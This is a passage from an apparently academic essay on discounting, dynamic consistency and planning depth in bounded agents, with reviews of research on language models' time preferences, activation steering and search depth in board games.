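| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 43% |
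| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 24% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.17 | 11% |

The rate falls because the impatient person gives almost no weight to distant rewards, so the patient one decides almost alone about the distant future. Offered 10 units now or 13 in the next period, the pair takes the 10, since the 13 are worth 13 × 0.70 = 9.1 now. If the choice is instead between 10 units in ten periods and 13 in eleven, the pair prefers the 13, which have a present value of 2.04 against 1.75 for the 10. Once the ten periods have passed, the pair prefers the 10 again.

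If the discount rates in a large group are exponentially distributed with mean k, the average weight at delay t is exactly 1/(1 + kt). This is the hyperbolic curve that Ballard and colleagues used to describe people who favoured the crop with the nearer deadline. A person who discounts hyperbolically may therefore have several goals, each with its own constant discount rate, but her choices alone would not show whether she does.

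Voting does not solve the problem, because Jackson and Yariv show that it leads to intransitive decisions. Suppose that three people with discount factors of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 vote on three streams of payments:

| Option | Paid now, in one year, in two years | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.7 | Value at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48, 0, 100 | 73.0 | 97.0 | 129.0 |
| B | 0, 140, 0 | 70.0 | 98.0 | 126.0 |
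| C | 34, 21, 100 | 69.5 | 97.7 | 133.9 |

Suppose three voters choose among options A, B and C by majority vote, two options at a time. Even if each voter's preferences are consistent, A can beat B by two votes to one, B can beat C, and C can beat A. The group's choice then depends on the order in which the pairs are put to a vote. An agent that chose its next action by majority vote among its goals could cycle in the same way.

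In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, three quarters of the participants who acted as social planners were biased toward the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent. About a third behaved as if they were simply adding up utilities, while the others also seemed to care how the benefits were distributed. The theorem would lead us to expect the planners' bias toward the present, but people are often biased this way in their own affairs too, and some of the planners may have brought that bias with them.

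### Which condition should a bounded agent give up?

Dynamic consistency is the easiest condition to give up, because an agent that decides afresh each day does not need to remember its plans. Giving it up can also be defended on principle, since it is not obvious that anyone is bound by what she wanted ten years ago. In the example, though, giving it up completely reduces the value of the agent's conduct from 3.20 to 1.00. The loss is smaller when the choice comes up only rarely, because the agent does not repeat the lapse every day.

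An agent could instead give up Pareto indifference and apply one discount factor to all its goals, whatever they imply about timing. This too requires no memory. However, a day of play is worth more than a day of work, so with any common discount factor the agent would plan consistently but always play. To avoid this, it would also have to revalue play. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 0.1 a day gives permanent play its original value of 1.00. An agent using that figure would always work, which is worth 3.00, or 94 per cent of the best plan. It would miss only the day of play at the start, because it would value that day at 0.1 instead of 0.5.

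The technical conditions matter less when the goals can be chosen. A programmer may be able to give every goal the same discount factor. If the goals consist only of money, the interest rate is a natural choice, since anyone who can borrow and lend at the same rate has a reason to compare sums at that rate. Pitis asks whether other goals also have an objective time preference, but does not answer. The agent could also drop a goal altogether. Ignoring play would again lead it to work every day, but dropping every impatient goal might also stop it from eating lunch.

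One argument for giving up expected utility is that real agents may not have the exchange rates it requires. A satisficing agent might insist on one day of play in every ten and work on the other nine. Judged from a day on which it plays, this schedule is worth 3.04, more than always working, and the agent never has to compare the value of play with that of work. But someone has to pick the number ten, and an agent with many such requirements may be unable to meet them all.

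For most agents, the best assumption to drop seems to be that the past does not matter. The satisficer has already dropped it, because it has to remember when it last played. Even an agent with little memory can easily store one number per goal, and historical discounting lets the agent choose how far to bind itself. If its preferences are unlikely to change, it can set η close to 1. If they may change a lot, a lower value is safer, as long as it is not so low that the agent never starts work. New information is a separate reason to abandon a plan, and none of these schemes is meant to stop an agent from acting on new information.

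### Language models and delayed money

Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, now drive many AI agents. Researchers have measured the models' time preferences with questions much like those psychologists ask people.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model would value as highly as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000, the discount weight at that delay is 0.5. They then fitted an exponential curve and a hyperbolic curve to the weights. Only the hyperbolic curve closely matched the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Across the models they tested, the hyperbolic curve fitted better as model size increased, and the exponential curve fitted worse.

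The shape of a discount curve cannot establish Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that the larger models place considerable weight on future value. A hyperbolic shape means that the discount rate falls with delay, as it does for the committee of two, but the initial rate can still be high. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per month gives a reward five years away a weight of 1/61, or less than 2 per cent, while an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.99 per month gives it 55 per cent. The main analysis also leaves out models whose answers did not produce a consistent discount curve, so we cannot use it to estimate how common such curves are.

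In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, with delays of up to 180 days. They estimated how the chance of choosing the later sum depended on the delay and on the premium for waiting. A longer wait should normally require a larger premium, but most of the models did not show this pattern. For Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, longer delays required a smaller premium. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern, although its exact trade-offs changed when step-by-step reasoning was switched on. All the models were fairly small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to the most capable ones.

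Even a model that gives orderly answers to one set of questions may look very different on another. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave several models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between money today and more money later. Researchers usually summarise the answers by the hyperbolic parameter k, here measured per day. We can translate it into what $100 in 100 days is worth today:

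| Who answered | k | Value today of $100 in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | $86 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $80 |
| People in a control group | 0.013 | $43 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $29 |

By this measure, the models were far more patient than people. Rios-Sialer and colleagues then varied the later sum in each question until the model's answer changed. For Qwen3-4B, the median k rose to 0.018, which makes $100 in 100 days worth $36 today. When the model reasoned step by step, they found a sum that changed its answer in only 10 of the 27 questions. In one of the others, it took $31 today over a guaranteed $620 in a week, which would require a k of at least 2.7, about a thousand times the figure from the questionnaire. Asked to answer as a heroin patient, it once argued for taking $14 today and then chose to wait for $280. These answers are too inconsistent to describe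 the model as either patient or impatient.

### Following instructions and deadlines

A model that assists people should perhaps adopt its user's time preference rather than have a fixed one of its own. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested whether twelve models could do this. They told each model to be future-oriented or present-oriented, then had it choose between small sums, such as 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks. From the answers they estimated a discount factor, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95, so an instruction could change it by at most 0.33.

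Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that maximum. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They also chose more patiently when told to act as a finance minister and less patiently when told to imagine a national disaster. Most of the other models barely responded to the instructions, and some, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. The question format may be part of the reason. Models had to reply with only the number of the question at which they would switch to the later payment, so a lower number meant more patience. A model could interpret the instruction correctly and still give a higher number when it should have given a lower one.

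Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a test with a more definite right answer. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts also set a time horizon for the outcome. If the horizon is one, two or five years, only the smaller sum arrives in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B, still chose the larger sum about half the time, because it nearly always chose whichever option came first in the prompt. The original Qwen3-4B did worse, choosing the larger sum 82 per cent of the time when the horizon was two years.

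The most capable models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the success of the Claude models to a crude rule of taking the smaller sum whenever the horizon is under ten years. But that rule is also correct, because the larger sum arrives after ten years, so these answers don't show whether a model applied a crude cutoff or reasoned about the deadline. The evidence against the smaller Claude models is stronger at horizons of 20 and 50 years, where both sums arrive in time but the models' answers began to depend on the order of the options. Claude Opus 4.7 still chose the larger sum at least 97 per cent of the time at these horizons. An experiment with several payment dates would be a fairer test of all the models.

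When the prompt gave no horizon, the order of the options strongly affected some otherwise successful models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the larger sum 94 per cent of the time when it came second and 17 per cent when it came first, so its average of 55 per cent mostly reflects the layout of the prompt rather than moderate patience. GPT-5.4 was steadier and also responded to the amounts. It took $100,000 in ten years 62.5 per cent of the time, and $300,000 or $500,000 every time.

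### Time preference inside one model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the source of these choices inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers copied parts of these lists from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another to see which parts changed the choice. This method and several others pointed to layers 17 to 35, and especially to one component of layer 24.

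The numbers in these layers are ordered roughly by time horizon, from seconds to centuries. Where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, this gradual ordering becomes a sharp division between short-term and long-term choices. So the model has fairly detailed information about the horizon but often fails to act on it. This may explain how a model can describe a deadline accurately in its reply and still choose something that arrives too late.

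The researchers could also shift the model's choice directly by adding or subtracting a fixed list of numbers at layer 22. Adding it multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, and subtracting it pushed the model toward short-term answers. In open-ended replies, adding it moved the model from dealing with immediate problems to discussing strategy. Larger changes made its writing worse. The layers where the researchers could best read the time preference were not the ones where they could best change it, so finding a preference inside a model does not by itself show where to intervene.

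Most of the internal results come from one small model, and much of the evidence comes from one kind of financial choice. The researchers repeated the copying experiment on nine Qwen3 models of different sizes, including this one. In all nine, the choice formed about two thirds of the way through the layers, but in the larger models it depended less on any single layer. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) similarly tries to shift a model's financial advice by adding numbers to its internal activations. The user asks whether to take one sum now or a larger one later. The amounts vary but the ratio between them stays the same, which is a useful precaution because a change in the advice might otherwise reflect the size of the sums rather than the delay.

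### What choices about money can show

Questions about money are a poor measure of patience even for people. Someone who can borrow and lend freely should prefer $20,000 in six months to $100,000 in ten years only if she can earn more than 18 per cent a year. If she can't, she should take the larger sum however impatient she is, and borrow against it if she wants to spend the money now. A model that always waits for the larger sum may simply be comparing interest rates correctly.

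Such choices are even harder to interpret when a language model makes them, because it neither receives the money nor waits for it. Its answer might be a preference, advice, or a guess at what a typical person would write. The difference hardly matters for a model that gives financial advice, because the advice is what affects the user. If its recommendation depends on which option comes first, the model is a bad adviser in any of these cases. The results are much weaker evidence about how an agent would divide its effort between a task due today and a project due next month.

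The usual questions also do not measure time inconsistency directly. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes a classic test for hyperbolic discounting, in which a model chooses between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. Someone who would wait the extra day in that case, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, appears to be biased toward the present. But she gave both answers on the same day. To find out whether she is time inconsistent, one would have to ask her again after 30 days, when the $100 was due.

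Researchers could run the equivalent test on an AI agent without using money. They could give it 100 steps to divide between a small task it could do at any time and a large one due at the end, and ask it at the start how it would spend each step. If it planned to begin the large task at step 20, but at step 20 went back to the small one without having learned anything new, it would be behaving like Pitis's agent.

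## How far ahead it pays to plan

An agent with 100 steps to divide between two tasks cannot compare all 2^100 schedules, so it has to simulate only the first part of a schedule and estimate the value of the rest. How far ahead it should simulate depends on how much computation each further step takes and how well the agent can predict the results of its actions.

### The cost of depth

If an agent has b options at every step, a full search to depth d has b^d endings. With five options, each further step multiplies the work by five. More computing power therefore adds little depth. Doubling the computing power adds log 2/log b steps, or 0.43 of a step when b is 5.

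| Options per step | Endings at depth 5 | Endings at depth 10 | Steps gained from twice the computing power | Steps gained from a million times the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 1,024 | 1 | 19.9 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 9.8 million | 0.43 | 8.6 |
| 30 | 24.3 million | 5.9 × 10^14 | 0.20 | 4.1 |

Uncertainty also adds branches to the decision tree, because the agent has to consider every possible outcome of each action. In *Heuristic and optimal policy computations in the human brain during sequential decision-making*, Korn and Bach (2018) note that this calculation may be more than a human brain can manage, as when a forager decides whether to look for food now or wait for better conditions.

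Planning takes less computation when different paths lead to the same state. Suppose the state depends only on how many of the 100 steps have gone to each task. After 50 steps there are 2^50 possible histories but only 51 possible states, and an agent that works backward from the end evaluates just 5,151 states in total. With ten tasks instead of two, there are about 47 trillion states. An agent with many goals may therefore be unable to plan far ahead even if each goal is simple.

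### Pruning, subgoals and better estimates

An agent that can evaluate 625 endings can search four steps deep with five options per step. If it keeps only two options at each step, it can search nine steps deep within the same limit, but it may discard the best plan. If its quick judgment keeps the best option 95 per cent of the time at each step, the best nine-step plan has only a 63 per cent chance of being kept.

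In two-player games, some pruning carries no risk. Once a player finds a reply that makes a move worse than another she has already examined, she can ignore the remaining replies to it. In the best case, she examines the strongest moves first, and a search of eight plies with five options per ply has to evaluate only 1,249 endings instead of 390,625. She can then look about twice as far ahead for the same work. But Huys and colleagues found in 2012 that people also prune parts of the decision tree in response to potential losses, even when this leads to worse choices.

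Subgoals reduce the search even more. A full search for a twelve-step plan with five options per step covers 244 million sequences. If the agent knows two states it should pass through on the way, it can make three four-step plans instead, which requires searching 1,875 sequences in total. With a subgoal every four steps, the number of sequences grows in proportion to the length of the plan instead of exponentially.

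*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that finds such states for itself. The agent can explore only a limited number of states in each search, and it mostly explores those for which the distance to the state plus the estimated distance from there to the goal is low. When it reaches the limit, it carries out a partial plan to a promising state and searches again from there. This works well unless a step that looks promising cannot be undone. In one of the paper's examples, an agent uses its first key to get closer to a gem, although it needed to collect two other keys first.

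A better estimate of the final position's value can replace a lot of search. If the agent searches d steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.9, an error in that estimate is multiplied by 0.9^d. Halving the error therefore has the same effect as searching 6.6 steps further, which takes about 40,000 times as much work with five options per step. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, used one neural network to prune the search by suggesting which moves to examine, and another to estimate who was winning.

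### Breadth against depth

An agent with a fixed budget must also choose between considering more options and looking further ahead on a few. Suppose the researcher has an hour to choose the topic of her next chapter from a list of twelve. She needs 5 minutes to judge how the first month of work on a topic would go, and another 25 to judge the rest. She can therefore examine all twelve topics briefly or two of them thoroughly.

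Suppose that a topic's value is the sum of an early part and a later part, which are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. A brief judgment considers only the early part, and a thorough one considers both. If both parts have a standard deviation of 1, the best of twelve topics judged briefly is worth 1.63 on average, and the better of two judged thoroughly is worth 0.80. If the later part's standard deviation is 5, the brief method still yields 1.63, but the thorough one yields 2.88. The thorough method is better only when the later part varies much more between topics than the early part does, with a standard deviation more than about 2.7 times as large.

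She could also spend 35 minutes on seven topics and the remaining 25 on the most promising, switching to the second best if that one turns out badly. This is worth about 1.6 in the first case and 3.1 in the second. It is the safest of the three methods if she doesn't know how much the later part matters.

### When a longer horizon makes decisions worse

An agent that has an accurate model of the world and ignores how much computation it uses never does worse by planning with its true discount factor. How much it loses by planning with a lower one depends on the problem. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of the rewards and the transitions between states that limit this loss. If an agent's actions don't affect its later situation, it loses nothing by considering only the immediate reward.

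Real agents mostly have to estimate their models from experience. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues found in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that such an agent can do better by planning with a smaller discount factor than its true one. This shortens its effective horizon even though it still cares about the distant future.

Their explanation is that the planning horizon controls how many policies the agent could end up with. At a discount factor of 0, the agent takes the largest immediate reward, whatever its data suggest about the consequences. As the factor rises, the data can lead it to more policies, and with few data, the policy that looks best may do so only by luck. This is overfitting, the same problem as fitting a complicated curve to five points.

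An invented example shows how this can happen. An agent can either take a sure reward of 1 today or back one of ten ventures, each of which pays 10 in ten days if it succeeds. Nine of the ventures succeed 5 per cent of the time and one succeeds 15 per cent of the time. With a true discount factor of 0.99 per day, the good venture is worth 1.36 and each of the others 0.45. The agent knows only how often each venture succeeded in past trials, and it treats that frequency as the true probability of success. The table shows the agent's average earnings, calculated with the true discount factor.

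| Past trials of each venture | Plans with a factor of 0.99 | Plans with a factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Unlimited | 1.36 | 1.00 |

After five trials of each venture, at least one will almost certainly have succeeded once, so its apparent chance of success is 20 per cent. The agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.99 values that venture at 1.81. This agent nearly always backs a venture, and two times in three it backs a bad one. The agent with a factor of 0.9 values a venture with one success at only 0.70, so it takes the sure reward. With enough data, the agent with the longer horizon does better instead, because the other agent never backs the good venture.

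Shortening the horizon is a crude remedy, because the underlying problem is that the agent trusts five trials too much. If it knew from the start that only one venture in ten is good, it would put the chance for a venture with one success in five trials at no more than 8 per cent. It would then take the sure reward without changing its discount factor. But this approach requires prior knowledge and extra computation, while lowering the discount factor is easy.

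Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, conclude that a shorter horizon might also help, especially when an agent can observe only part of its situation. They analyse the choice of discount factor, which sets how far ahead the agent plans, as a trade-off. A low factor biases the agent against later rewards, and a high one makes its policy more sensitive to chance features of the data.

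Errors also compound when an agent feeds each prediction into the next. If its model predicts each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, a prediction is more likely than not to be right up to 68 steps ahead. At 80 per cent, the limit is three steps. The same agent may know some situations far better than others, so using a single horizon is wasteful. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a program learn how errors accumulate around each state and set its horizon there accordingly. The program learned good policies significantly more efficiently than the methods they compared it with, which included methods with and without a model of the world.

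The researcher with the two-year book can probably predict next week's writing fairly well but next year's hardly at all, so a day-by-day schedule for the whole period would be mostly guesswork. She still has reason to care about the deadline and to estimate roughly how much work remains.

### How far people look ahead

In most activities, psychologists cannot observe how many steps a person simulates, so they infer search depth from choices. Van Opheusden and colleagues did so in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), using four-in-a-row. In this game, two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to line up four wins. A full search from the empty board covers 1.4 million move sequences at a depth of four plies (single turns by either player) and 1.4 billion at six.

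Van Opheusden and colleagues modelled a player who scores positions by simple features, such as the number of pieces in a row, and searches a tree of moves and replies. They estimated how deeply each person searched by fitting this model to the person's moves. People looked 4 to 6 plies ahead and experts looked further than novices, according to Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), who later gave the same game to language models in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. The tree search predicted people's moves better than a rule that scores only the position right after each move. To reach such depths, people must examine very few of the possible moves, so the depth estimates depend on how accurately the model describes which moves people examine.

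How far ahead people plan also varies with their experience and with how random the environment is. Collins and colleagues (2026), cited by Chen and colleagues, found that people playing a game for the first time rely on fast simulations that do not look far ahead. This may be resource-rational for a beginner, since it gives reasonable results with little effort. Lei and colleagues (2026) report that people plan less when the environment is more random.

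In *Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit*, Ott, Marković and colleagues (2020) had 89 participants each play 60 rounds of a task with two goals. In each round, participants received 15 offers, one at a time, and could accept or refuse each one. Some offers added a point to score A or score B, and others moved a point from one score to the other. Participants earned 5 cents if one score was at least 10 after the last offer, and 10 cents if both were.

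Looking ahead can change the best choice. Suppose a participant has 9 points in each of two scores, A and B. The current offer would move a point from B to A, and two more offers will follow. If she accepts, she reaches one goal immediately. But if she refuses, any later offer will let her reach one goal anyway, and her chance of reaching both is one in eight, compared with one in sixteen if she accepts. Refusing is worth 5.6 cents on average, and accepting is worth 5.3.

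At the start of a round, there are about 35 trillion possible sequences of offers and choices. A computer can still find the best policy easily, because these sequences lead to only 441 combinations of scores. On the first trial, 42 per cent of participants' choices between balancing the scores and favouring one of them differed from the optimal policy's, whereas random choices would have differed about half the time. By the last trial, only 4 per cent of participants' choices differed.

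Ott and colleagues explain this with a formula in which the chance of balancing the scores depends on

1.82 × (the expected gain from balancing, according to a full plan) + 0.55.

The numbers are typical values for the group, and the 0.55 represents a fixed preference for pursuing both goals together. In the first third of a round, the expected gain or loss averages 0.12 cents, so planning contributes about 0.2, less than the fixed preference. In the last third, the average is 0.89 cents and planning contributes about 1.6. Participants discounted very little, so impatience does not explain their early choices.

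The experiment doesn't show that people stopped planning when the goals were far off. The formula includes a full plan at every trial, and it fitted the data better with constant weights than with weights that changed during the round. Someone who always planned to the end, but imprecisely and with a slight preference for balance, would make the same choices. Ott and colleagues acknowledge that an agent following their formula would save no computation. They also found that the scores influenced people's choices less in the first half of a round, as one would expect if people began with a fixed preference.

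However people made their early choices, it cost them little. They earned 388.5 cents on average, about 4 per cent less than the 405 cents for the optimal policy. The early choices mattered least and were the hardest to work out, so it made sense to save effort on them.

In *A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex* (Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues, 2019), participants in a brain scanner accumulated two assets and were paid according to whichever was smaller at the end. Their choices best fitted a planning horizon of 7.5 trials instead of the optimal 20. An agent that looks only 7.5 trials ahead would tend to correct an imbalance between the assets sooner than necessary, because it ignores many later chances to do so. Here too, the horizon was inferred by fitting a model to choices, without observing the planning itself.

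### Search depth in language models

Language models can write out their reasoning, which gives researchers a record they lack for people. Chen and colleagues had 27 models play four-in-a-row against one another, with four games per pair. They counted three models twice because each played at two levels of reasoning effort.

The companies behind 13 of the 27 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, gave access only to summaries of the reasoning, which leave out intermediate steps. Chen and colleagues could therefore analyse only the other 14, from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. Their figures for depth exclude most of the leading commercial models of 2025, and the study included no model released in 2026.

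The 14 models produced 9,696 reasoning traces. GPT-5 read each trace and listed the moves the player had considered and the replies it had imagined to each. A human annotator did the same for 140 traces and found the same maximum depth as GPT-5 in 98.6 per cent of them, although the whole tree matched in only 75 per cent.

The average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across models, with a mean of 1.78. A model typically considered its own move and often one reply, while people search 4 to 6 plies. The actual gap may be smaller, because the human figures come from a fitted model and the models' figures come from written text. A player who writes that a move creates an open row of three has taken several later moves into account without naming any of them.

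Models that searched more won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, also built larger search trees and won more games when Chen and colleagues set its reasoning effort to high instead of medium. They take this as evidence that searching more improves play. It is good evidence that more reasoning improves play, but some of the improvement could come from checking the board more carefully rather than from searching more.

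In a regression of win rate on breadth and depth together, only breadth had a significant effect (coefficient 0.075, p = 0.0025). The coefficient for depth was −0.015 (p = 0.82), but with only 14 models, its standard error is about four times the size of the estimate. The data are therefore consistent with an effect of depth larger than the estimated effect of breadth.

Breadth may matter so much because overlooking a single square can lose the game. If the opponent has three in a row, a player who does not consider the blocking move loses on the opponent's next move, no matter how far ahead she follows the moves she does consider. Chen and colleagues also found that models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats relative to their own won more often.

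### Whether deep search affects the choice

To test whether the models used the lines of moves they wrote down, Chen and colleagues compared two main rules for choosing a move. Both rules score positions by the features that van Opheusden and colleagues used for people. The full-tree rule scores the final position of each line in the trace and works backward, assuming that each side picks its best move. The myopic rule scores only the position right after each candidate move.

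Suppose that move A leads to a position with a score of 3, but the opponent's reply lowers it to −5. Move B leads to a score of 1, and the reply lowers it to 0. The myopic rule favours A and the full-tree rule favours B. A third rule takes a weighted average of the two scores for each move, with weight w on the later score. Chen and colleagues call w a discount factor, but it does not measure impatience. A is then worth 3 − 8w and B is worth 1 − w, so a player chooses B if w is above about 0.29.

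The myopic rule fitted the choices better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. When the rules disagreed and one was correct, it was the myopic rule in 1,236 cases and the full-tree rule in 512. The best value of w was close to zero for every model. For people, searching the tree had fitted better than scoring only the next position.

The result depends partly on how one scores positions. With a more general set of features, the myopic rule still fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models, but w was now 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort. At medium effort, GPT-OSS-120B would favour B in the example above, so later positions had some influence on its choice.

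The trees also cause a difficulty because a trace may extend one candidate through the opponent's reply but stop at the first move for another. The full-tree rule then compares a position in which the opponent has just moved with one in which the player has, so a candidate may look worse merely because the player examined it further. Chen and colleagues showed with simulated choices that their method can usually tell the two rules apart, but this does not rule out that the models followed a third rule that uses deep lines in another way.

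Chen and colleagues therefore also edited the traces of three models and had each model choose its move again. They always removed the paragraphs that stated the final decision. The table shows how often the move changed when they removed other parts as well.

| What they also removed | Moves that changed, in each of the three models |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.0 to 2.1% |
| All analysis of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
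| All analysis of the unchosen move with the longest analysis | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Analysis of the chosen move, except paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, with the deeper paragraphs restored | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

The analysis of the chosen move clearly influenced the choice, but restoring the deeper paragraphs made almost no further difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep lines and then choose based on shallow ones.

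Another possibility is that the model followed the deeper line to decide which move was strong, and then no longer needed that line to repeat its choice. A paragraph that says only that a move looks strong mentions nothing beyond the first move, so it stayed in when the deeper paragraphs were removed. A stronger test would be to remove a deep line before the model has drawn any conclusion from it and have the model write the rest of its reasoning afresh. Researchers could also replace a winning line with a losing one and see whether the model's verdict changed.

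If the models really are myopic, the myopia may be justified. Chen and colleagues suggest that imagined positions may become less reliable with depth, so that relying on them would do more harm than good. This applies the argument of Jiang and colleagues to a board game. One could test it by showing a model the correct board after each move it imagines. If the model discounts deeper lines because its imagined positions are unreliable, it should then give those lines more weight. If it still ignores them, a more likely explanation is one that Chen and colleagues also offer, that the models cannot carry the value of a distant position back to the first move.

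### Planning without written steps

A language model also computes before it writes anything. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token it makes a forward pass, which is a single run through the layers of its network. Planning within a forward pass does not appear in the text.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps ahead a model can plan. They described to the model a network in which several paths of equal length lead out from one starting point, and asked which first step leads to a given end point. The paths look alike near the start, so a model can beat guessing only by tracing the connections between the end point and the start. For most of the tests, they trained each model on paths of a single length and told it only whether its final answer was right.

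| Model | Longest path on which it beat guessing |
|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, with extra training on the task | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt and reasoning switched off | 7 steps |

These figures are generous, because Xu and colleagues counted a length as solved if a model did detectably better than chance for at least one number of paths. But they could not train GPT-5.4 on the task, so its true limit may be higher. Larger models gained more in breadth than in depth. The small network failed with ten paths to choose from, while the trained language models handled ten easily.

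Finding the method seems harder than carrying it out. Language models trained on paths of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but some models trained on five-step paths could solve paths of up to eight steps. Saparov and colleagues (2025), cited by Xu and colleagues, trained small networks on a mixture of short and long paths and reached at least 15 steps. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write down their steps, the models solved 20-step paths, the longest they tried, after only 20 rounds of training.

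A step in this task is much easier than a ply in four-in-a-row. The paths do not branch after the start, so a model working backward from the end has only one connection to follow at each step. Seven steps require seven lookups in a row, whereas seven plies would require comparing many possible moves and replies. GPT-5.4's result therefore does not mean that it could search seven plies ahead without writing.

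How far ahead a model's internal computations look also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information a model's internal states just before it begins to write share with its states later in the text. The early states contained information about tokens well beyond the next one on tasks that required looking ahead, but mostly about the next token when only local grammar mattered. They also retained information about correct continuations that the model did not go on to write. These results are averages over many texts, and shared information is not in itself a plan, but they are another reason to suspect that models look further ahead than their written traces show.

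## How much thinking to spend on each goal

An agent that plans further ahead for one goal has less time to think about the others. Before starting work on Wednesday, the researcher may have to decide how to organise the report, which topic to choose for her next chapter, and how to travel to a conference in the spring. She can think longer about one of these decisions only by thinking less about the others or by starting work later.

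### The value of computation

In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating a piece of thinking as an action, with a cost and an uncertain benefit. If U(a) is the agent's estimate of how good action a would be, the value of a computation c is

VOC(c) = expected value of [highest U(a) after c] − [highest U(a) now] − cost of c.

Suppose the researcher is inclined to write her chapter on topic A, which she values at 50. She thinks topic B is equally likely to be worth 30 or 60, and she could find out which by spending half an hour in the library. Half the time she would switch to B and gain 10, and otherwise she would stay with A, so the half hour improves her decision by 5 on average. If half an hour of her time is worth 3, the value of the computation is 2 and she should go to the library.

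If B could be worth 48 at most, she should choose A at once, because nothing she might learn would change her choice. In *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter from Russell and Wefald's book, Liu (1999) lists this as one of two reasons not to compute. The other is that the expected gain is too small to justify the time. A choice between two well-understood and nearly equal options is hardly worth thinking about, though it may feel difficult.

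The definition leads to a stopping rule. The agent carries out the computation with the highest value, then reassesses the values, and it acts as soon as no computation has a positive value.

### Several goals and one budget

When an agent thinks longer about one goal, it has less time to think about the others. To divide its time well, it needs to know how much more thinking would improve its decision about each goal. Dividing time is easiest if the agent can stop thinking at any point and still have an answer. Dean and Boddy, in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988), called procedures that allow this "anytime algorithms".

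Let Qᵢ(n) be the expected value of the agent's decision about goal i after n steps of thought, and suppose that it has T steps in total. Imagine that each step has a price λ, and that the agent chooses the number of steps nᵢ for each goal separately, so as to maximise

Qᵢ(nᵢ) − λnᵢ.

If these numbers add up to T, no other division of T steps is better. Subtracting λ for each step takes the same total, λT, from every division, and no other division does better on any single goal after the subtraction. So the agent should think about each goal until the next step would add less than λ. This is the stopping rule for a single decision, with λ subtracted for each step, and it is also the rule of equal marginal returns applied to thinking.

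Suppose the researcher has eight steps of ten minutes each. The table shows what each step would add.

| Step | Report | Chapter | Trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 16 | 10 | 2 |
| 2nd | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 3rd | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| 4th | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 5th | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 6th | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The eight largest gains come from three steps on the report and five on the chapter, for a total of 65. Dividing the steps three, three and two among the three goals would yield 57. The first step on the report is the most valuable, but the chapter gets more thought because further thinking about it remains useful for longer.

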